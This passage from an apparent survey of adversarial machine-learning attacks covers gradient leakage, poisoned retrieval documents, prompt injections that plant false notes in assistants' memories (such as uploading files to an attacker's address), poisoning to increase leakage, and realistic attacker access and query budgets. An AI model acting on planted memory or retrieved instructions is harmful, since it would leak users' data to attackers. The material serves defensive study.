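Some systems have to keep updating. Software that detects attacks on industrial plants often retrains on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this retraining. While the detector is learning, the attacker feeds it readings that imitate those of a corrupted sensor, so that the detector accepts such readings as normal when the real attack comes.

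### Gradients that reveal training data

Federated learning departs from the two-stage division in another way. Private data can leak before there is a finished model to query, because the parameter changes that each device sends to the server depend on that device's data.

Take a spam filter that computes a score s = w·x + b, where x is the list of word counts in a message. If δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to s, the chain rule gives a gradient of δxᵢ for the weight of word i and δ for the bias. Anyone who sees both can divide one by the other:

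xᵢ = (∂ℓ/∂wᵢ) / (∂ℓ/∂b)

Suppose a phone trains on one spam message that contains "pills" twice, "offer" once and "meeting" not at all. Early in training, the filter gives it a spam probability of 0.6. With the usual loss, δ is the probability minus the correct answer, or 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The gradients for the three weights are −0.8, −0.4 and 0, and the gradient for the bias is −0.4. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the exact word counts of 2, 1 and 0. Because δ is negative, the phone's owner must have marked the message as spam.

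If the phone averages the gradients of a hundred messages, the division yields only a mixture of their word counts. In a deeper network, an attacker can start from a random input, compute its gradient and adjust the input until the gradient matches the one the phone sent. This also gets harder as the number of examples grows. A dishonest server can also make reconstruction easier through its choice of model. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) cites attacks in which the server picks an architecture that exposes the training examples in this way.

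The leak happens before the model is finished, so limiting queries to the finished model does not prevent it. The devices can instead add noise to their updates, or encrypt them so that the server can recover only the sum.

### Planted documents and stored memories

Many language-model systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the documents closest to a question and places them in the model's input. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that plants texts in the document collection. Planting five texts per target question among 2,681,468 clean ones made the model give the attacker's chosen answer to 97 per cent of the target questions.

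Planting false text in the documents a model retrieves leaves its parameters unchanged, so the attack works through the input, as evasion does. But its timing matches poisoning, because the attacker writes the text in advance and someone else's question later retrieves it. Recovery is easier than from poisoned training, since the operator can delete the document without retraining once someone finds it. Earlier attacks often copied the target question into the planted text, which made the text easy to filter out. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by mixing the false content with harmless passages. One defence that discards suspicious clusters of documents reduced the attack's success, but it also made the system considerably less useful on questions that depend on retrieval.

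An agent's memory allows a longer delay between attack and harm. Assistants increasingly store notes about their users, such as preferences and current projects, and consult them in later conversations. A prompt injection in a web page or document that the assistant reads once can make it store a false note. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to an address that belongs to the attacker.

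For the attack to work, the assistant must store the note, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step on six models. When the models controlled their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored notes meant to change later actions in 6.5 per cent of attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 97 per cent. The memory system retrieved at least 94 per cent of such notes when the later task was on a related topic, but at most 18 per cent when it was not. Once a note was retrieved in a related task, the models acted on it 60 to 89 per cent of the time. The whole attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5 per cent of unrelated ones.

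*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by running agents through long sequences of tasks with a single poisoned observation in the first task. A simple planted instruction changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 15 to 46 per cent of sequences, and an instruction optimised for the memory system did so in 30 to 71 per cent. In longer sequences, the effect weakened over time in four of the systems. In the fifth, Letta, it still appeared in about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

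These agents started with empty memories, which favours the attacker. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted instruction affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and none in Letta. An assistant that someone has used for a year may therefore be harder to poison than a new one.

Deleting the original note may not end the attack, because an agent that acts on a planted instruction records what it did, and that record can become a second copy. When the planted instructions were optimised, up to 17.5 per cent of the sessions in which they resurfaced drew only on such later copies. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that storing and retrieving notes freely helps an agent with long tasks but also gives an attacker more openings.

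Companies have already tried to use memory this way for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Some of these instructions told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

Memory also makes some backdoors possible without access to training. *MemPoison* (2026) describes a false memory that stays dormant until a query containing a trigger retrieves it. The attacker still acts twice, but both times after the model has been trained.

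### Poisoning that increases leakage

An attacker who can act at two stages can use one attack to strengthen another. Tramèr and colleagues showed that poisoning the training data can make membership inference far more accurate. Their example is a classifier that gives each input the majority label of its nearest training examples, in this case three. The attacker wants to know whether a certain picture of a ship is in the training set, and adds one copy labelled "ship", one labelled "frog", and a nearly identical picture also labelled "frog". If the real picture is in the data, the three nearest examples are the picture and its two copies, and "ship" wins by two votes to one. If it is absent, the near-copy takes its place and "frog" wins, so the attacker needs only one query to find out.

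A similar attack works on neural networks. The attacker adds several copies of the target image, all with the same wrong label, so that the network learns the correct label as an exception. The network's confidence in the correct label then depends heavily on whether it trained on the correctly labelled original. Before the attack, the network gave the correct label for one picture of a ship a probability of 99.99 to 100 per cent if it had trained on the picture and 99.98 to 100 per cent if it hadn't, which is too close to tell apart. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, the ranges were 0.4 to 28.5 per cent if it had trained on the original and 0 to 2.4 per cent if it hadn't.

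The researchers used LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, on 250 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA alone found 7 per cent of the members. With eight mislabelled copies of each target as poison, it found 59 per cent. To find half of the members, the attacker had to accept a false-positive rate of 24 per cent without poison, but only 0.05 per cent with it. Poisoning helped most on the images that had been hardest to attack. Among the hardest 5 per cent, four copies raised the share of members found from 0.1 to 43 per cent. With poison, the attack also no longer needed shadow models, the part of LiRA that takes the most computation, because a single confidence threshold for all images worked almost as well.

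Poisoning also made extraction easier. Tramèr and colleagues added 64 sentences to a language model's training text and then recovered a secret six-digit number in a median of 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

The attacker must know the target, or something that looks like it, before training begins. The researchers did not try to hide the poison, and a developer who searched for duplicate images with conflicting labels should find it easily. Differential privacy also limits the attack, because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

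Poison that looks like an ordinary contribution is harder to find. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, consider a company that fine-tunes a model on examples from its users. The attacker submits normal questions with answers, along with requests such as "Please provide a question about" a given topic, each answered with one of those questions. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions it has seen in training, including other people's. In one model, adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 others let the attacker recover 8.84 per cent of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.38 per cent. The best filter they tried missed most of the poison. The data consisted of mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't show how readily personal details would leak.

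The tampering can also come before the victim has any data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes "privacy backdoors", in which the attacker publishes a pre-trained language model that has already over-memorised certain target texts. When a victim fine-tunes it on private data, the model partly forgets the targets that are missing from that data, and its loss on them rises. Its loss stays low on the targets that are present, so the attacker can infer which ones the private data contains.

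Poison can also have the opposite effect. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned training data so that membership tests on language models did much worse than guessing. Such a test tends to point to the wrong answer, so membership tests are weak evidence in a dispute if someone with a stake in the result could have contributed to the training data.

### What defenders can check, and when

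Before release, a developer can examine the data, the weights and the model's behaviour on chosen inputs. Accuracy tests catch crude poisoning, tests on subgroups catch some narrower poisoning, and running a strong evasion attack gives an estimate of robustness. For privacy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend an audit with canaries, artificial records that the developer adds to the training set to measure how much the finished model reveals about them. Before connecting an outside model to anything, Smith and Ingram advise checking its digital signature or checksum and testing it in isolation. A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that the publisher planted. The tests should cover the quantised version if that is the one people will run.

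Tests before release can't cover documents and memories that don't exist yet, so an operator has to check these as the system reads or stores them. Pulipaka and colleagues tried adding instructions that tell the assistant not to form memories from outside content. With the best version, the share of notes about behaviour that Kimi-K2.6 stored fell from 95 to 6.2 per cent, but an attacker who adapted to the new instructions raised it to 64.6 per cent. With the same defence, the share stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeated queries that suggest model copying or a search for an adversarial example also appear only in operation. When a system retrains on its users' inputs, each update is in effect a new release, and the developer can compare it with the previous version on a fixed set of trusted examples before switching over.

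Some attacks are discovered only after they have caused harm. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an error made in operation back to the training examples that caused it. The method works only if the developer has kept the training data and a record of where each part came from and which model versions used it. Old versions of the model help to show which update introduced the fault. For an agent, the equivalent record is a log of each memory's source and of later memories derived from it, so that the operator can delete the derived memories along with the original. For suspected model theft, the equivalent record is the query log.

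Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, since a store of old training data and queries is worth stealing. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping only hashes, which can later confirm whether a particular file was in the training set. But finding poisoned data still requires a copy of the original files.

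## What access each attack needs and how often it is granted

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided what the attacker could see and change. The owner of a deployed model makes that decision, so an attack that needs more access than the owner allows will work only if the attacker can get around the controls.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists what an attacker must know and be able to alter in six common attacks. The table below adapts that list and adds other attacks, including reprogramming. An empty cell means the attack can work without that kind of access.

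| Attack | Training data | Labels | Parameters | Test inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, white-box | | | Knows | Changes | |
| Evasion, through queries | | | | Changes | Sees |
| Evasion, through a surrogate | Has similar data or a similar model | | | Changes | |
| Poisoning with wrong labels | Adds or relabels | Changes | Sometimes knows | | |
| Clean-label poisoning | Changes | | Often knows | | |
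| Poisoning in federated learning | | | Changes, through updates | | |
| Backdoor, through data | Changes | Usually changes | Sometimes knows | Adds trigger | |
| Backdoor, through a published model | | | Changes | Adds trigger | |
| Membership inference | Has similar data | | | Chooses | Sees |
| Training-data extraction | | | | Chooses | Sees |
| Model extraction | | | | Chooses | Sees |
| Property inference | Has similar data | | Usually knows | | |
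| Reprogramming, white-box | | | Knows | Changes | Sees |
| Reprogramming, through queries | | | | Changes | Sees |

The outputs cell for white-box evasion is empty because an attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its outputs on their own computer. An attacker who reprograms a model to get free computing still has to see the target's outputs, since they contain the answers to the new task.

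### "Black-box" before and after training

A black-box evasion attacker can usually query the model, but a black-box poisoning attacker may never do so. A person who buys an expired domain and puts poisoned images at the old addresses doesn't know which developers will download them, what other data those developers use, how they filter it or what kind of network they train. The attacker may never find out whether the poison worked. To compensate, they can train several surrogate networks and choose poison that works on all of them.

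A query limit can therefore stop a black-box evasion attack but not black-box poisoning, so an assessor has to ask about the two kinds of access separately. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment method for owners of machine-learning systems, includes questions about what feedback an attacker can get during training, what measurements they can see after deployment, and how easily they could tamper with the retraining data.

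### What 271 practitioners allowed

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to measure how often real systems grant the access that researchers assume. Between April and July 2023, each participant completed a questionnaire about a single project, stating whether third parties could access the training data, parameters, test inputs and outputs.

The most common arrangement, at 32.8 per cent, let outsiders query the model and see its outputs but gave them nothing else. Another 25.1 per cent allowed no access of any kind. In 7.4 per cent of cases outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, and in 1.8 per cent they had access to everything. The researchers then counted the projects that met the conditions for each attack:

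| Attack | Projects that met the conditions (%) | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | 4.1 | 11 |
| Backdoor, through direct access to the training data | 4.7 | 13 |
| Black-box evasion | 34.6 | 94 |
| Model extraction | 35.3 | 96 |
| Membership inference | 37.3 | 101 |

The last three figures are close together because these attacks all rely on queries and outputs. Some other projects were so open that an attack would have been pointless. In 4.1 per cent of cases, for example, an outsider could have obtained the model itself and would not have needed to copy it through queries.

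These percentages are shares of all 271 people, but 68 of them skipped at least one of the four access questions. Among the 203 who answered all four, about 44 per cent allowed queries with visible outputs and about 33 per cent allowed nothing, so the published figures probably understate both groups.

Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample was not random, and 77.1 per cent of the participants' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. The reported margin of error of about six percentage points assumes a random sample. The estimates for the rarer conditions also rest on very few people. With 11 cases out of 271, the true share for white-box evasion could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7 per cent even if the sample had been random.

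Participants also reported only the access they knew about, so the survey misses leaks and stolen credentials. It gives every project equal weight, whether ten people use it or a hundred million. It dates from 2023, when fewer companies had connected language models to their products, and it excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

Later surveys do not update the figures. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals about their training, their concerns and the security problems they had encountered for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. The security-training company SANS polled 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners for its 2026 AI survey, but the summary in its *SEC536* covers adoption, governance and staffing rather than what outsiders can access.

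### How much data a poisoner can alter

Papers on poisoning tend to let the attacker alter a large share of the training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on such attacks, mostly in computer vision. Grosse and colleagues took the share of data each attack altered from this review. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attack altered 10 to 30 per cent of the data, and in the other three it altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attack altered 10 to 30 per cent, and in the other 12 it altered less.

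Few outsiders have that much control. Only 6.6 per cent of participants said that third parties could access their training data. The researchers also asked what share of the training data came from public sources, where an attacker might tamper with it before the company collects it. About 30 per cent of participants used no public data, and 20.4 per cent used some but less than 10 per cent. At most 10.7 per cent used between 10 and 30 per cent, the range the papers study most.

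This comparison is rough. The questionnaire had no option between 15 and 25 per cent, which must have made the middle range look emptier than it was. A company's share of public data is also only an upper limit on what an attacker can alter, and usually a very loose one. The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 a year held 0.01 per cent of one dataset. By that measure, assuming an attacker can alter 10 per cent of the data is unrealistic even for a company that trains entirely on public data. But small amounts of poison can be enough, since the simple backdoors took only 250 documents.

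Attackers may still be able to poison a private dataset through the public sources it draws on. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, about 42 per cent took at least 1 per cent of it from public sources. The 4.7 per cent figure for backdoors excludes attackers who poison the data at its source.

It also leaves out attackers who supply the model. Of the participants, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3 per cent said they used no such models. A third-party model can contain a backdoor, and ekr (2026), in *ai security policy*, points out that even models run locally may behave maliciously if untrusted third parties trained them. Only 12 of the 32 backdoor papers consider a victim who fine-tunes a third-party model.

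Attackers can also gain access through software. Of the participants, 88.8 per cent used open-source code to develop their models. Vassilev and colleagues include third-party libraries, and even the random number generator, among the code an attacker might modify. Such an attack can be hard to carry out because the altered library must first reach the victim's machine.

### How many queries an attacker can make

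Grosse and colleagues made a similar comparison for queries. They took the assumed budgets from Mahmood and colleagues' evaluation of 11 black-box evasion attacks and Oliynyk and colleagues' survey of 40 model-extraction papers.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-extraction papers that need this many | Practitioners who allow this many (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.5 |
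| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4 |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | | | 15.6 |

The remaining 19.1 per cent of practitioners did not answer. The attacks in most papers need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2 per cent of practitioners set a limit in that range. The others mostly allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries.

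A system without a query limit is open to attacks however many queries they need, so needing fewer queries helps only against systems with a limit. The gain is largest below 100 queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against about 24 per cent of the projects, and reducing that to 100 would raise the share only to about 29 per cent. Reducing it to a handful could add up to 15.5 percentage points more, for a total of about 44 per cent.

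Even these estimates mix two units. Grosse and colleagues asked how many outputs a third party could query during the whole time the model was available, whereas evasion papers usually count the queries for one altered input. At 100 queries per image, 1,000 queries would produce only ten altered images. However, the questionnaire's lowest option was "fewer than 10", so the 36.5 per cent listed as allowing no queries presumably chose that, and some of their systems may accept a few.

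A small query budget is enough to test with LiRA whether a few people's records were in the training data, but copying a large network takes far more queries. Many models in industry are small, however. Just over half of the participants reported inputs with between 10 and 1,000 features. If such a model is a logistic regression with 100 features and returns precise probabilities, an attacker can recover all its parameters with 101 well-chosen queries.

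The survey did not cover reprogramming, but its query figures give a rough estimate of how many participants allowed enough queries for it. Tsai and colleagues needed more than 10,000 queries for each commercial service they reprogrammed. Of the survey's participants, 16.7 per cent allowed more than 100,000 queries or set no limit. Some of the 7.4 per cent with limits between 1,000 and 100,000 would also have allowed enough.

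### What comes back from a query

The number of queries matters less if the attacker learns little from each one. *AdvSQLi* (2024) describes attacks on web application firewalls, services that inspect requests to a website and block the suspicious ones. With most of these services, the attacker learns only whether a request went through, based on the website's status code. Attackers of network intrusion detectors learn even less. These programs watch a network's traffic and alert its managers, so an outsider sees neither a score nor a label. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) concludes that attacks that need queries are impractical there. An outsider can still make random changes or craft an attack on a surrogate model. In the paper's experiments, regular retraining on recent traffic also made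 evasion less effective, even when the new data contained no adversarial examples.

Image services return some scores, but not the full list that many attacks require. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, it returned a varying number of labels for each image, with scores that did not seem to be probabilities. The researchers also had no complete list of the possible labels. They still made the service label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

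In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by the access they assume. Only one, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for a service that returns scores for just the top few labels, although many commercial services work this way. Suya and colleagues found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data. They consider this perhaps the most realistic case, since anyone can collect images from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private dataset.

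They then tried to fill the first gap by adapting the Square Attack, which changes random squares of an image, to a service that returns only the top label and its score. The adapted version beat the earlier attack by Ilyas and colleagues but mostly did worse than an attack that uses only the label. An attacker who also sees the score should be able to do at least as well, so these results reflect the state of research more than the safety of returning a score. Scores could help attackers a great deal. At a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attacks that force a chosen label succeeded almost every time when they could use all the scores, but only 20 per cent of the time with labels alone.

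### A retest on a cloud service

Researchers usually test black-box attacks on a copy of the model on their own computer, which is faster and cheaper than querying a commercial service. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, argue that this makes the attacks look more effective than they are. The longer version of their study, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), describes how they built an image-classification service with standard networks on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They ran three attacks on 1,000 images, against both a local model and the service, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

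The Square Attack and Bandits, which estimates gradients, did clearly worse against the service. The third attack, SimBA, is a simple method that changes one pixel at a time. It succeeded about 5 per cent of the time in both settings, so its success rate had little room to fall.

The main cause was resizing. A cloud service shrinks a large photograph to the size its network expects. In many earlier tests, the researchers had added their changes after this step, which a real attacker can't do. A real attacker has to alter the original photograph, which has many more pixels, and this slows the Square Attack's random search. Bandits also wastes queries on gradients that are zero, because the service computes the smaller image from only some of the original pixels, and changing the others has no effect on the output.

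Two other common shortcuts favour the attacker. One is to leave out JPEG compression, which can remove part of a faint pattern, even though services often receive images as JPEG files. The other is to allow colour values below 0 or above 255, which a real service rejects. Bandits sends such images while it estimates gradients.

Time is also an obstacle, but a smaller one. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service takes 0.5 to 2 seconds for each, so 1,000 queries take between 8 and 33 minutes. But cloud services spread requests over many machines. Google Cloud Vision answered one request in 0.45 seconds and 20 simultaneous requests in 1.12 seconds. Working on several images at once cut the total attack time to about a fifth, with little effect on the success rate.

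These results show that some published success rates do not carry over to a service that resizes its inputs. They are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, because the target was the researchers' own service rather than a commercial one, and two of the three attacks succeeded less often because their designers had not planned for resizing. An attacker who guesses the network's input size can make changes that survive resizing.

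### Tests that make attacks look too weak

Suya and colleagues found flaws that work in the opposite direction. One is comparing an attack with a weak baseline. The paper that introduced an attack called ODS-RGF gave it four surrogate models and compared it with the Square Attack, which had none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on the images for which those failed. This combination needed 117 queries on average and succeeded every time, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. Anyone who relied on the original comparison would have overestimated the number of queries an attack needs by a factor of about ten.

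Another flaw is that researchers often stop surrogate attacks too soon, after a fixed number of steps such as 40. These attacks improve an adversarial example step by step on the attacker's own computer. One succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time at the usual stopping point and nearly 80 per cent when it ran for longer. The longer run still took less time than 40 steps of a rival attack. Real attackers have no reason to respect a step limit, so Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time.

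However, the attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The example fools the surrogate almost immediately, long before it is likely to fool the target, so success on the surrogate gives little guidance. More steps don't always help either, since the success rate against one adversarially trained model peaked after about ten steps and then fell.

Many tests are also too easy to show which attacks are better. Nearly every attack fools an ordinary classifier if any wrong answer counts and the permitted change is large enough. Differences appear when the attacker needs a specific wrong answer or the model has had adversarial training, and a better attack matters most in these cases.

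### Cheap attacks and public weights

Attacks that use few queries have worked on commercial services. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90 per cent on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with two queries per image. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack that used 20 surrogate models fooled Google Cloud Vision on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries each. At that rate, a lifetime limit of 100 queries would allow attacks on about 34 images.

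The definition of success was generous, because any change in the top label counted, even one from "dog" to "puppy". Forcing a chosen label takes more queries. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes a single demonstration on Google Cloud Vision that took about 400 queries and also used surrogates. Methods that rely mainly on queries did less well on another service, Imagga. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020), six earlier attacks succeeded on 30 to 70 per cent of images within 500 queries, though the test used only 20 images.

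Some attackers may not need any optimisation. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that changes such as adding noise, rotating the image or removing its colour fooled three of the four cloud services tested almost every time, and the fourth, Amazon's, about half the time. People can see these changes, so they don't suit every purpose, but they could still work for someone who only wants to get a banned picture past a filter. All of these tests are at least four years old, and the companies have probably replaced the models since.

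The criticism of published threat models is therefore right about the typical attack and the typical system. Few outsiders can alter a tenth of a company's training data, and many cannot query its model at all. Deployed systems may still be unsafe, because about a third of the projects in the survey allowed queries and showed the outputs, and the attacks that fit a small budget often rely on surrogate models.

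Good surrogates are easiest to get when a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it. They can attack it as often as they like without sending a query, then use the result on every product that runs the same weights. Gmail's file-type detector was vulnerable in this way because Google had published its parameters. In the survey, 7.7 per cent of participants said outsiders could obtain their model. That figure excludes companies that fine-tune a public model and keep the result secret, but an attacker who identifies the original model can still use it as a surrogate because it shares most of what the target has learned.

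Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on query limits when assessing a system's security, since the owner can change them at any time. An owner who notices an attack can tighten the limit, but can't take back weights that others have downloaded. A developer who publishes a model, or builds on a public one, therefore has good reason to test it against a white-box attacker, even though such access was rare among the 271 projects.

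## How often each attack is studied and how often it occurs

Researchers have studied evasion far more than the other four families. However, few recorded incidents involve the kind of evasion they usually study, and practitioners have tended to worry more about poisoning.

### A ranking from 1,932 papers

One ranking covers all five families. The Israeli company Adversa AI collected 1,932 papers for *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI* (2021). Researchers had posted them between 2010 and 2019 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers, often before peer review. The company classified the papers as attacks, defences, surveys or tools, then counted the attacks they described.

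| Attack | Share of attack cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 81.0 |
| Poisoning | 6.8 |
| Membership inference | 3.5 |
| Backdoor | 2.3 |
| Model extraction | 1.9 |
| Attribute inference | 1.3 |
| Trojan | 1.2 |
| Model inversion | 1.2 |
| Bypassing watermarks | 0.6 |
| Reprogramming | 0.2 |

These are shares of attack cases rather than papers, so a paper that tests three attacks presumably counts three times. Adversa found "over 1000" cases, so the 0.2 per cent for reprogramming may be only two or three cases.

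The ranking below evasion depends on how finely the list divides each family of attacks. Adversa lists backdoors and trojans separately; together they make up 3.5 per cent. Membership inference, model extraction, attribute inference and model inversion together make up 7.9 per cent, so privacy attacks as a family rank second, ahead of poisoning.

Adversa also gives totals for three broad groups, but they don't match the sums of the shares in the table. It puts "manipulation" at 82.6 per cent, but evasion and reprogramming add up to 81.2. "Infection" is 9.5 per cent, against 10.3 for poisoning, backdoors and trojans, and "exfiltration" is 7.8, against 8.5 for the remaining attacks. The ten shares add up to 100, so the difference can't come from attacks missing from the list, and Adversa doesn't explain it. The largest gap is 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to affect evasion's lead.

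The company advises clients on AI security, so it has a commercial interest in making the overall threat look large. It calls the AI industry "terrifyingly unprepared" and forecasts a market worth $2 billion to $6 billion by 2025. But that interest gives it no obvious reason to favour evasion over poisoning.

A bigger limitation is that 84 per cent of the papers Adversa counted date from 2018 and 2019, so its ranking for the whole decade mostly reflects those two years. It counted 5 papers from 2014, 617 from 2018 and 1,002 from 2019. Adversa also left out papers on general robustness that involve no malicious attacker. Many of these use adversarial examples, so including them would probably have widened evasion's lead.

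### Counts since 2020

The field has grown much larger since then. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues give a figure of 11,354 references on arXiv from 2021 to July 2024, almost six times Adversa's total for a decade. The two searches may have used different criteria, and the NIST total does not rank the attacks by how often they are studied.

The *FRAME* risk-assessment method comes with a dataset that sorts published attacks from 2010 onwards by what the attacker wants to break. Attacks on integrity account for over 80 per cent of the records and attacks on availability for 4 per cent, which leaves less than 16 per cent for privacy. Integrity includes backdoors and much of poisoning as well as evasion, so the first figure is not directly comparable with Adversa's 81 per cent for evasion.

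The dataset also counts variants separately, so a paper that tests a white-box and a black-box attack on both images and text produces four records. This inflates the counts of attacks that are easy to repeat. The developers used GPT-4o to extract the details from each paper. When they checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8 out of 1.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) give a narrower count in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They collected 359 papers on AI security and safety from the four main security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and kept 260 after removing work on subjects such as using AI to detect attacks. Model extraction and model inversion made up about a quarter of these, compared with 3.1 per cent in Adversa's ranking. More than 64 per cent fell under adversarial attacks or the heading "instruction tuning", which the researchers discuss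 together with prompt injection.

Interest in stealing models may have risen, but the two sources also differ. Security conferences have long covered theft and leaks, whereas arXiv includes many papers from computer vision, where researchers mostly attack models by altering images. Comparing the two sources therefore can't separate a change over time from a difference between research communities.

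### What language models have changed

Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the papers in FRAME's dataset. The number of vision papers rose sharply from 2017 to a peak in 2021, and during that period there were ten times as many papers on vision as on language. Research on tabular data, such as loan applications, also levelled off after 2021. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) links this to growing interest in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

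Researchers can turn to new targets quickly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) counts 58 attacks on robots and other physical agents that run on foundation models. Seven date from 2022 to 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. The largest group, with 25 attacks, targets models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. Earlier research was mostly about jailbreaking language models that planned a robot's actions.

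Language models have also made attack research easier to start, because anyone with a chatbot account can test a jailbreak without computing a gradient. Zhang points out that every new model or interface gives researchers a new target, and cites a surge of work on membership inference after the release of the GPT models.

Whether evasion still leads by as much depends partly on how it is defined. This report counts jailbreaks and prompt injections as evasion, and under that definition language models have probably kept its share high while changing what most of the attacks look like. Its share has fallen if those attacks are counted separately. None of the recent counts is detailed enough to measure the share under either definition.

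### Why researchers chose evasion

An evasion experiment takes little computation. A researcher can download a trained network and a standard set of test images, compute a few gradients for each image and have a result the same day. A poisoning experiment requires at least one new round of training for every version of the poison, and the strongest membership inference tests require training many shadow models.

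Benchmarks made the results of evasion attacks easy to compare. Two teams that use the same images and the same limit on changes to each image can each report accuracy under attack, and the lower figure indicates the stronger attack. Poisoning results are harder to rank because they depend on more settings, including the share of data the attacker controls, the choice of target and the length of training.

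Images also make good demonstrations, because readers can see that a picture has hardly changed. Adversa gives this as a reason for the popularity of image data, which made up 60.8 per cent of the attacked datasets in its collection, compared with 10 per cent for text. Image classification alone accounted for 43.4 per cent of the attacked applications. Malware detection, where attackers have a much clearer motive, accounted for 4.3 per cent.

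Once evasion had a lead in research, it kept that lead partly because researchers tried to break each new defence and, when an attack succeeded, worked on another defence.

### More attacks than defences

Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 review papers and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The average ratio was 2.15 to 1 in 15 other surveys that allowed the calculation.

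The imbalance between attacks and defences varies by publication venue. Papers at security conferences and journals included 2.1 attacks for every defence, compared with 1.12 at AI venues. Among the AI venues, the ratio was 4.64 at the vision conference CVPR but 0.82 at the general machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where defences outnumbered attacks.

The result also depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. Suya and colleagues' review of black-box attacks cites more than 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews of differential privacy or of guardrails against jailbreaks cite more defence papers than attack papers. A sample with more reviews of defences would have produced a lower ratio of attack papers to defence papers.

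Other counts are closer to even. In Adversa's collection, 49.0 per cent of papers dealt with attacks and 47.2 per cent with defences. The review of embodied agents lists 58 attacks and 61 defences. The evidence for a general imbalance is therefore weaker than the evidence for an imbalance in particular areas, such as computer vision and conference papers on security.

Zhang's explanation is that researchers hold attacks and defences to different standards. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to work on many models, resist attackers who know about it and leave the models useful. Even then, a later attack can discredit it.

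Zhang considers the objection that a field may need more attack research while it is still learning what the threats are. A count of papers is also a poor measure of protection, because one good defence can stop many attacks. If 20 papers describe ways to alter an image and one describes a training method that resists all of them, the defender is in a strong position despite the 20 to 1 ratio.

### Looking for attackers who compute gradients

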